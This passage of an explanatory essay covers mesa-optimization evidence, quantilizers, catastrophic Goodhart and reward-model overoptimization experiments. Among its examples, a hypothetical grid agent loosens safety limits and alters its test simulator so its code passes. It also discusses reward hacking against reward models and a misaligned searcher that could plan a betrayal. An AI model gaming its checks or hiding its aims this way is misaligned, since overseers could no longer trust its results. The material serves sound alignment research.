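*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues this work on a version of the network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The paper uses activation patching, in which researchers alter a position slightly and copy pieces of the network's internal activity from one run into another. If copying a piece changes the network's move, that piece carried information the move depended on.

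*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned priors, its preferences for certain moves, can override what it finds by looking ahead. The paper suggests that other chess networks may have the same conflict. If so, finding a search algorithm inside a network isn't enough to show that the algorithm chooses the network's actions.

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, plans its moves. Some of its internal channels represent the paths along which it will push the boxes, and other parts extend those paths. On a very large 40-by-40 level, the network failed because the plan faded and it couldn't extend the plan beyond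 10 to 15 squares. After the researchers altered its weights, it got at least halfway through the level.

Some capable networks work differently. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general method.

The evidence for large language models is thinner still. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers never showed it a board, but they could read the full position from its internal activity. When they edited that internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is good evidence that it models the game, but predicting legal moves doesn't require searching for good ones. Demski's missile also has a model of the world and may not search.

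The survey cites an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by Anthropic, which found some evidence that the model plans ahead within a single line of text. That counts against the idea that a system trained to predict the next word can only think one word ahead. But planning within a line is far short of searching through long plans that affect the world, and the survey leaves open how much language models plan.

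In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected that a network able to play chess well on its own would have to learn something like a tree search. The chess and Sokoban results partly support this, but the networks look ahead only a limited distance, and only some of the time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* points out that most of this research describes particular mechanisms rather than everything a network does. None of it shows a trained network searching widely for ways to achieve a goal of its own.

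### Why the source of the bits matters

In the toy model, the ranking of the systems reverses when we move each one to a situation that its training didn't cover. Tuning contributes nothing there, because it was specific to the old situations, but search still works. The system with ten kinds of situation drops from 102.5 bits to 5, the one with forty drops from 35 to 20, and the one with a thousand keeps all 31.6. A test on familiar problems would therefore pick the wrong system as the strongest in new ones.

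For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned about systems that search. A searching system can adjust to a new situation immediately, while training can correct its behaviour only afterwards, by changing the network. A tuned rule will often just fail in a new situation, as the saved option did, but a searcher with the wrong goal may still pursue that goal competently. Search depends on the system's model of the world, however, so a searcher may also fail if that model is badly wrong in the new situation.

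Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make search less likely by training many specialised systems, each on a narrow range of tasks. In the toy model, this reduces N and therefore the share of search. But it also makes each system much stronger in the situations it was trained for, and a strong system with a harmful rule can do damage there without encountering a new situation.

Steering by fixed formulas instead of searching doesn't make a guided missile safer. Demski argues that a system could steer powerfully toward something people don't want without comparing any options internally, and that the result could be severe misalignment. He expects such a system to be less likely to explicitly plan a betrayal, in which it behaves well until it can get away with something worse, but he adds that nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident.

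Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about systems that consistently push toward an unsafe goal. They assume that search is enough to produce this behavior, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

Robustness in Flint's sense doesn't by itself show whether a trained system is doing its own optimizing. A superintelligent machine whose only aim was to keep a cap on a bottle would be more robust than an ordinary bottle cap, because it would defeat people who tried to remove the cap. But tuned rules can be robust too if training covers a wide enough range of circumstances. An inspector who looked only for internal search would miss a system that ran on such rules, however dangerous they were.

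## When does a limit on bits put a limit on harm?

For quantilizers, a limit on bits also limits harm. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proved this in a 2016 paper. She was concerned that a utility function may leave out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

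### Taylor's bound

Let D(a) be the baseline probability of action a, and let Q(a) be the probability that a quantilizer with fraction q takes it. Let c(a) be a hidden cost of the action, which is never negative and doesn't appear in the utility function. Then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a), summed over all actions a

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. With q = 0.1, it is at most ten times as high.

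*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the proof, which has two steps. The first shows that Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a. To build a quantilizer, we rank the actions by utility and work down from the top, giving each action its baseline probability divided by q until the probabilities add up to 1. The last action to get any probability gets only what is left, which is at most D(a)/q, and the actions below it get none. The second step replaces each Q(a) in the expected cost with D(a)/q. Since no cost is negative, this can't make the sum smaller, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most the baseline's expected cost divided by q.

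If a disastrous action has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. Suppose one in a million baseline actions is disastrous. A quantilizer with 10 bits has q = 1/1,024, so its probability of disaster is at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand. With 20 bits the bound is above 1, so it does not rule out even certain disaster. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous. The quantilizer comes close to these limits only if the disastrous actions rank near the top, as they might if crashing the market were unusually profitable.

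Taylor also proved that no other system with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. If a system makes an action m times as likely as the baseline does, and that action causes all the hidden harm, the expected harm is m times the baseline's. The system's worst case therefore depends on the largest such ratio. A quantilizer keeps every ratio at or below 1/q and gives as much probability as it can to the best actions, which maximizes expected utility within that limit.

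### Ten bits without the bound

Other systems with the same score in bits don't have this guarantee. Suppose 2²⁰ actions (about a million) are equally likely under the baseline, and a system always picks the 1,024th best (2¹⁰). The share of actions at least as good is 2¹⁰/2²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, so the system scores 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If that action is the only disastrous one, the system raises the probability of disaster from 2⁻²⁰ to 1.

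The table compares this system with two others. The last column gives the probability of disaster if the only disastrous action is the one the system is most likely to take.

| System | Yudkowsky's score, averaged | KL divergence | Worst-case probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer that picks from the top 1,024 | 11.4 bits | 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 |
| Best of 1,024 draws | 10.8 bits | 8.6 bits | about 1 in 1,024 |
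| Always the 1,024th best | 10 bits | 20 bits | 1 |

The system with the lowest score on Yudkowsky's measure has by far the worst possible outcome. Matching each system to a quantilizer doesn't reveal the danger either. If the utilities are evenly spaced, the second and third systems both score 9.0 bits.

Best-of-n can only return an action it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a particular action in n tries is at most n times its baseline probability. Best of 1,024 can therefore multiply the probability of a disaster by at most 1,024.

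The example applies to any system that always responds to the same situation with the same action, because such a system puts all its probability on one action. Its score measures how high that action ranks, but not how rarely the baseline would have produced it.

A limit on KL divergence would have ruled out the third system, which scores 20 bits. However, KL divergence is an average of logarithms of ratios, while Taylor's bound depends on the largest ratio. A system that stays within 10 bits of KL divergence can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 55%, while a 10-bit quantilizer can raise it to at most 0.1%. Even 0.12 bits of KL divergence can raise it to 1%.

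### What the bound takes for granted

The baseline must be safe. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption for baselines made of human demonstrations. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but probably won't leave out mistakes they often make. But if the demonstrators regularly take a hidden risk, a quantilizer may take it much more often.

A baseline's safety is also hard to measure. Carey recorded 3,835 runs of a simulated hopping robot as demonstrations. If no run in a sample that size ended in disaster, we could be 95% confident only that the baseline's disaster rate was below about one in 1,300. A quantilizer that picked from the top 1% might still cause a disaster in almost 8% of runs.

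Hidden benefits can also mask hidden costs. Suppose half of the baseline's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000. The baseline looks harmless because the average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 1/2 might pick only from the costly half. Carey proved that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying the baseline guarantees any level of performance. If hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either copying the baseline or maximizing the stated utility, and a quantilizer in between guarantees less. Taylor's bound on the probability of disaster still holds, but a good average no longer shows that the baseline's disaster rate is low.

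Finally, the bound applies to a single choice, and MIRI warned that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a trader makes ten trades, picking each from the top tenth of the baseline. Each pick can make a trade up to 10 times as likely as it is under the baseline, so a particular sequence of ten trades can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. If a crash takes ten reckless trades in a row and the baseline makes a reckless trade one time in ten, the baseline causes a crash once in ten billion sequences, but the quantilizer might cause one every time. If each trade instead did its own separate damage, the expected total would be at most ten times the baseline's. To get the tenfold bound for the whole sequence, the trader has to rank complete ten-trade plans and pick one from the top tenth.

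Carey tested approximate quantilizers, trained to imitate the best recorded runs, on three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, and a system trained to maximize the reward stayed on the right-hand hill. The quantilizers beat the maximizer at the real aim in all three tasks. Only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping robot task, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers could also lose the theoretical guarantee, because they learned from a sample of the baseline and only approximated the right probabilities.

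### Goodhart's law and the tail of the error

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory. Factories that make more paperclips tend to be more useful to their owners, but a factory that makes an extremely high number is probably bad for them.

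El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the proxy's error, meaning the probability of extreme differences between the proxy and the true utility. If the tail is long, optimizing the proxy can be counterproductive.

Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and we find an option whose proxy value is 10. It could have V = 5 and X = 5, or V = 0 and X = 10. The first combination is about 70 billion times as likely, because a bell curve makes one very extreme value much rarer than two moderately extreme ones. In this case, a high proxy value is good evidence of high true utility.

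Now suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. An error above 10 has a probability of one in a thousand, while an error above 5 together with a true utility above 5 has a probability of about two in a billion. Almost every option with an extreme proxy value therefore has a large error and an ordinary true utility.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. An error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, and the bell curve is light-tailed.

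### Large proxy rewards at almost no KL divergence

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the language model toward answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty keeps the model close to the version it started from:

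maximize E[U] − β × D(π‖π₀)

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the original one and D is the KL divergence. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the original. Developers hope that the reward model's errors will stay small if the policy doesn't move far.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a limit on KL divergence from the baseline can fail to limit the average proxy reward. If the baseline's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any reward M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the baseline below ε.

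The proof constructs such a policy. We choose a high reward level t and make all answers above it more likely by the same factor, until their total probability is c/t. We make all the other answers slightly less likely to compensate. Since every answer above t adds more than t to the average when it occurs, the average reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × log₂ [ (c/t) / P(U > t) ]

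where P(U > t) is the baseline probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t grows. With a light tail it need not. If the baseline probability halves with every unit of reward, for example, the logarithm is close to t, so raising the average by c always costs about c bits.

The table applies this to a baseline whose proxy reward averages 1.5 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The true utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows the largest increase in true utility that any policy with the same KL divergence could achieve.

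| Reward level t | How often the new policy exceeds t | Average proxy reward | KL divergence | Largest possible gain in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 time in 100 | 151 | 0.32 bits | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 1,000 | 1,501 | 0.048 bits | 0.26 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 15,001 | 0.0065 bits | 0.09 |

The proxy reward grows without limit while the possible real gain shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name means that the end result is no better than without optimization, not necessarily that anything terrible happens.

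However, the same theorem applies to harm. If the baseline's hidden harm is heavy-tailed, because rare accidents are far worse than ordinary ones, some policies with almost no KL divergence from the baseline have arbitrarily high expected harm. By contrast, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's, however heavy the tail.

With light tails, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average proxy reward, and any gain in proxy reward goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the true utility V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true utility grow without limit. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the baseline probability of each answer by exp(U/β) and then rescales. Since U = V + X, this factor is exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so it favours high true utility as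 strongly as high error.

The result requires the error to be independent of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except when V is between −1 and 1, where it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Very high proxy values then come mostly from large errors, which occur only when V is between −1 and 1. As we select for higher proxy values, the average true utility goes to zero, even though all the tails are light and the proxy is right on average for every value of V.

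### How far the theorem applies to real reward models

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the KL divergence and the proxy reward would both grow without limit, which could let the true utility grow too. They are more pessimistic about the common practice of holding the KL divergence near a fixed target. The model can then raise its reward by making occasional cheating more extreme, and stay near the target by letting the quality of its other answers decline.

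They also tested whether two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small model based on Pythia 1.4B, give heavy-tailed rewards. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately like a bell curve, and so did the small model's rewards for random strings. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random strings were heavy-tailed.

The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, or 19 bits, which is far from catastrophic Goodhart. However, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the search couldn't exclude rarer ones with far higher rewards. Light-tailed rewards also don't make the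 errors independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why optimizing reward models harder can lower true quality in practice.

A reward with a minimum and a maximum prevents the problem. The KL penalty then gives a guarantee like Taylor's for quantilizers, because it limits how much more likely any answer can become. If the proxy reward always lies between 0 and 1, exp(U/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), so the best policy makes no answer more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the base policy does. With β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million disaster becomes at most about 2% likely.

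Limiting the reward can distort the goal, though. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses are naturally heavy-tailed. If its designers cut off rewards beyond a certain size, the agent has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### How many bits a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) count bits of information about what people want, rather than bits of optimization power. They ask how many of these bits a designer has to give a very capable agent before it is safe to let the agent maximize a proxy reward.

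In the paper's model, the agent knows exactly how likely each outcome is under each policy, and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it, which is what "consequentialist" means in the title. Training a system to imitate human actions isn't consequentialist in this sense.

In their model, Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two reference points. The first is the best performance of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there. They treat this harmless result as the status quo. The second is the performance of a capable agent that maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. They assume this is much worse because such an agent could make the world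 unrecognisable, so harm in their model comes from competence.

In the paper, performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two reference points. The designer can set the threshold as high as the status quo, so "catastrophic" may mean only slightly worse than doing nothing.

Their main example is an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a blackout. The designer could forbid this trick, but there are too many others to list in advance.

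The main theorem gives the minimum information that a safe proxy must contain:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(v‖w)

Here r* is the true reward, which lies between −1 and 1, r̂ is the proxy, and I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. The safety threshold is v, and w is the average true reward from maximizing an unrelated reward function, plus half its standard deviation. D(v‖w) is the KL divergence of a coin that lands heads with probability v from one that lands heads with probability w. Attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

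A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and one in a thousand is safe. The outcomes fall at random into a billion groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group. The designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which group that will be. The agent will choose the outcome the proxy ranks highest in that group, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in many groups. Doing this in half the groups takes D(0.5‖0.001) ≈ 4 bits per group, or about 4 billion bits in total.

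Marklund and colleagues expect the real numbers to be far larger. In the grid example, they estimate that specifying one complete outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

Their conclusion depends heavily on these estimates. The first factor grows in proportion to 1/p, but the second grows only with the logarithm of 1/w and so reaches terabytes only if w is almost exactly zero. In the simple case, 4 billion bits is about 500 megabytes. That would be too much to collect from people choosing between pairs of answers, since each choice conveys at most one bit. It is less clearly too much for a system that also learns from large amounts of human writing, although nobody knows how many bits about human preferences such writing contains.

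The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known clusters, and all the outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. They argue that if all the outcomes in a cluster are reachable in the same circumstances, the agent still needs about as many contingencies as before. But people's preferences also follow patterns across clusters. A rule such as "don't disable safety equipment" covers very different situations, and neither version of the theorem allows for such rules.

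### Bits of specification and bits of selection

The information in a proxy is different from optimization power. Suppose a designer wants one particular action out of 2²⁰. Naming that action takes 20 bits, and the agent then has no need to search. If the designer instead asks only for as much money as possible, the agent may search through all 2²⁰ actions for the most profitable one. Choosing that action takes 20 bits of selection, but the designer has conveyed very little about which actions are acceptable.

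The length of a goal doesn't measure how well it specifies what people want, either. A randomly generated reward function might take a billion bits to write down and contain no information about anyone's preferences. So Kosoy's correction, which subtracts the goal's length from the score, doesn't show whether the goal is safe.

In this model, an agent with a poorly specified goal is dangerous because nothing limits its selection. Marklund and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that maximizes

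λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P₀)

where P is its distribution over policies, P₀ gives equal probability to all the policies that look best before anyone has information, and λ is the optimization pressure. They prove that, however few bits the designer conveys, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which this agent beats the status quo on average. The only requirement is that some of the policies in P₀ sometimes turn out better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

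For small λ, the expected true reward changes by about λ times the covariance of the proxy and true rewards across the policies in P₀, so even a weak positive correlation gives a small gain.

Suppose P₀ contains 1,000 policies. Five hundred of them have a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.5, while 499 have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. The last policy has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1. At λ = 0, the average true reward is 0.548. It rises to 0.570, close to its peak, at λ = 1.5, then falls to 0.23 at λ = 5. At λ = 10 it is −0.96 because the agent almost always picks the harmful policy.

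The theorem shows only that a suitable λ exists, and the gain may be tiny, as it is here. To find the right λ, the designer would need to know how the true reward changes under optimization pressure, but the designer couldn't write down the true reward in the first place.

Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to update the proxy while the agent learns about its environment. In the simple case with a billion groups, a designer who could wait until the agent knew which group it could reach would need about 4 bits instead of 4 billion. But the agent would then have to consult the designer before acting.

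## What happens in experiments when a proxy is optimized harder?

In the example with 1,000 policies, the true reward rose a little and then collapsed as optimization pressure grew. Researchers have measured curves of this shape by optimizing language models and other systems against flawed rewards. Their experiments also test whether KL divergence is a useful measure of how much optimization has occurred.

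### A large model in place of people

Paying people to judge every answer in such an experiment would cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model's score for an answer counted as the answer's true quality. The gold model also chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these choices and tested them on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

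The researchers then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning.

The table shows best-of-n applied to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy had 12 million parameters.

| Answers drawn | Answer kept, in summary | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
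| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten draws the program found the right answer, but with more draws it replaced that answer with worse ones that the proxy scored higher. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. "True reward" in this experiment therefore means the gold model's score.

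Scores on a single question jump around like this, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves. The gold score rises to a peak and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the average gold score relative to the starting model's average, in standard deviations. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, in nats. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried made worse predictions.

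"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, a KL divergence of 5.9 nats (8.5 bits). It then tested the formula on up to 60,000 draws, or 10 nats (14.4 bits), and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence than a good fit to data already seen.

### Where the peak lies

Under these formulas, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the highest score rather than the distance at which it occurs. The score returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

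Suppose a best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 draws. The formula then predicts that the curve returns to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. Nobody tested the formula that far out, but it suggests that the curve falls slowly as draws are added past the peak.

The gold score peaked higher when the proxy was larger. In the reinforcement learning runs, α stayed nearly constant as the proxies grew and β fell smoothly, so the peak also came at a larger KL divergence. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. The size of the language model being optimized made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

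Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy's only error is independent noise that follows a bell curve, part of any gain in the proxy score doesn't carry over to the gold score, which lowers α, but the gold score still can't fall. They think it falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on short answers, where the longer ones were better, may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

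### The same reward at different distances

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and before the score starts to fall. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the starting model already writes, so it stays close to that model, and its KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model that the previous step produced, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

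Some of the extra divergence may be unrelated to the reward. Suppose an answer has 100 places where two wordings are equally good, and training happens to shift each choice from 50/50 to 90/10. Each shift adds 0.53 bits, as with the weighted coin, so the model ends up 53 bits of KL divergence from its starting point without becoming better or worse. A small, well-chosen change could also greatly alter a model's behaviour with very little KL divergence.

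Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Within one method it works well, giving clean curves and a consistent position for the peak. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, and later peaked at a higher gold score. However, the proxy score can only be used to compare systems optimized against the same proxy.

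This finding limits what we can learn about an AI system from a KL divergence in bits. If one developer reports 50 bits from reinforcement learning and another reports 10 bits from best-of-n, we can't tell which system has gone further past its peak, or whether either has passed it.

The experiment also casts doubt on the usual remedy of subtracting a KL penalty during training. The penalty raised the proxy score the model could reach at a given KL divergence, but it didn't raise the gold score. It had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

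### Measuring visited states instead of actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, still measure how far a system has moved from a base policy, but they compare the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they choose, and they use chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence.

The first change matters when a system makes a series of choices. Suppose the base policy leaves a safe state 1% of the time at each step, and a new policy leaves 2% of the time. The two differ by less than 0.006 bits per choice, but after 50 steps the new policy is 64% likely to have left the safe state, compared with 39% for the base policy. One of the paper's simulators, in which a program controls a diabetic patient's insulin, has a similar problem. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change in actions, but it pushes the patient's blood glucose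 far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement over the base policy. For almost any such penalty, they construct an environment where a policy improves the penalized score but lowers the true reward. They therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures, meaning the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less.

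The second change makes rare behaviour more expensive. Chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖base) = the average of (μ_π / μ_base − 1) over what the new policy does

where μ_π and μ_base are the two occupancy measures. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An action that becomes 1,000 times as likely contributes about 10 bits to the KL average but 999 to the chi-squared average.

Limiting chi-squared divergence therefore restricts rare disasters more than limiting KL divergence does, but less than a quantilizer does. The 10-bit quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 1,023. Another system with the same chi-squared divergence can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 3%, compared with 0.1% for the quantilizer and 55% for a system limited to 10 bits of KL divergence.

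### A guarantee from correlation

The paper's main theorem applies to a proxy that has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. For any policy that never does anything the base policy never does,

G ≥ (1/r) × [ G̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

G is the gain in true reward over the base policy, and G̃ is the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy.

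The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². A policy at a given chi-squared divergence from the base policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most the square root of the product of that variance and the divergence. Any gain in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

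Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 2 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, the square-root term in the theorem is 1.2, so the true reward has risen by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. If the divergence is 25, the term is 3, and under the theorem the true reward may have fallen by as much as 1.25 standard deviations.

The theorem can show that a policy is better than the base policy, but it doesn't guarantee that such a policy can be found. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the right-hand side never rises above zero. A developer would also need to know r, and measuring a correlation with the true reward requires some way to observe that reward.

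They tested the idea in five environments. Since they couldn't calculate occupancy measures directly, they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output to estimate the ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
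|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | Uses a small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
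| Tomato garden | Counts all tomatoes as watered if the robot stands in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty led to a lower true reward than the base policy's in every environment. In the traffic simulator, a car controlled by the program stopped permanently on the on-ramp. The cars already on the highway then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the cars behind the stopped car never got onto the highway.

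The penalty on states and actions did better than the penalty on actions alone in all four environments where they differ. For a chatbot that gives a single answer to a single prompt, the two are equivalent, so only the change from KL to chi-squared divergence applies. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ again as developers train language models to hold long conversations and use tools.

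In the glucose simulator, most of the improvement came from counting visited states, since a KL penalty on states and actions already reached −48.9. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on visited states alone reached −10.24, which beat every chi-squared version. The language model results favor chi-squared divergence more clearly. A separate model compared each trained model's answers with the base model's. One of the five runs with a KL penalty won only 12% of these comparisons, while all five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54%.

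These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because the table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers could find only by looking at the true reward. The right strength can be hard to guess. In the traffic simulator, doubling one chi-squared penalty moved the median from −54.35 to −1.35, with a very wide spread between runs.

### More data and newer models

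Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models to find how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

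They also explain why the curve first rises with the square root of KL divergence. Suppose the true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy picks answers without regard to them. A policy within K nats of the starting policy can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For example, a KL divergence of 8 nats allows a gain of at most 4 standard deviations.

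Data sets a second limit. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers, and nothing in it helps to choose among the others. The full result is

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, the data limit rises from 3.8 standard deviations at 600 comparisons to 5.2 at 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

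The experimental results are consistent with this slow growth. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic formulas fit this proxy's results about equally well. For the larger proxies, the square-root version of log M fitted slightly but significantly better. The trend also held after the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

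The experiment used best-of-n and a method that reweights the sampled answers to approximate ideal reinforcement learning. Because neither method trains the language model, the experiment extends the best-of-n half of Gao and colleagues' result to newer models but does not test the half on real reinforcement learning.

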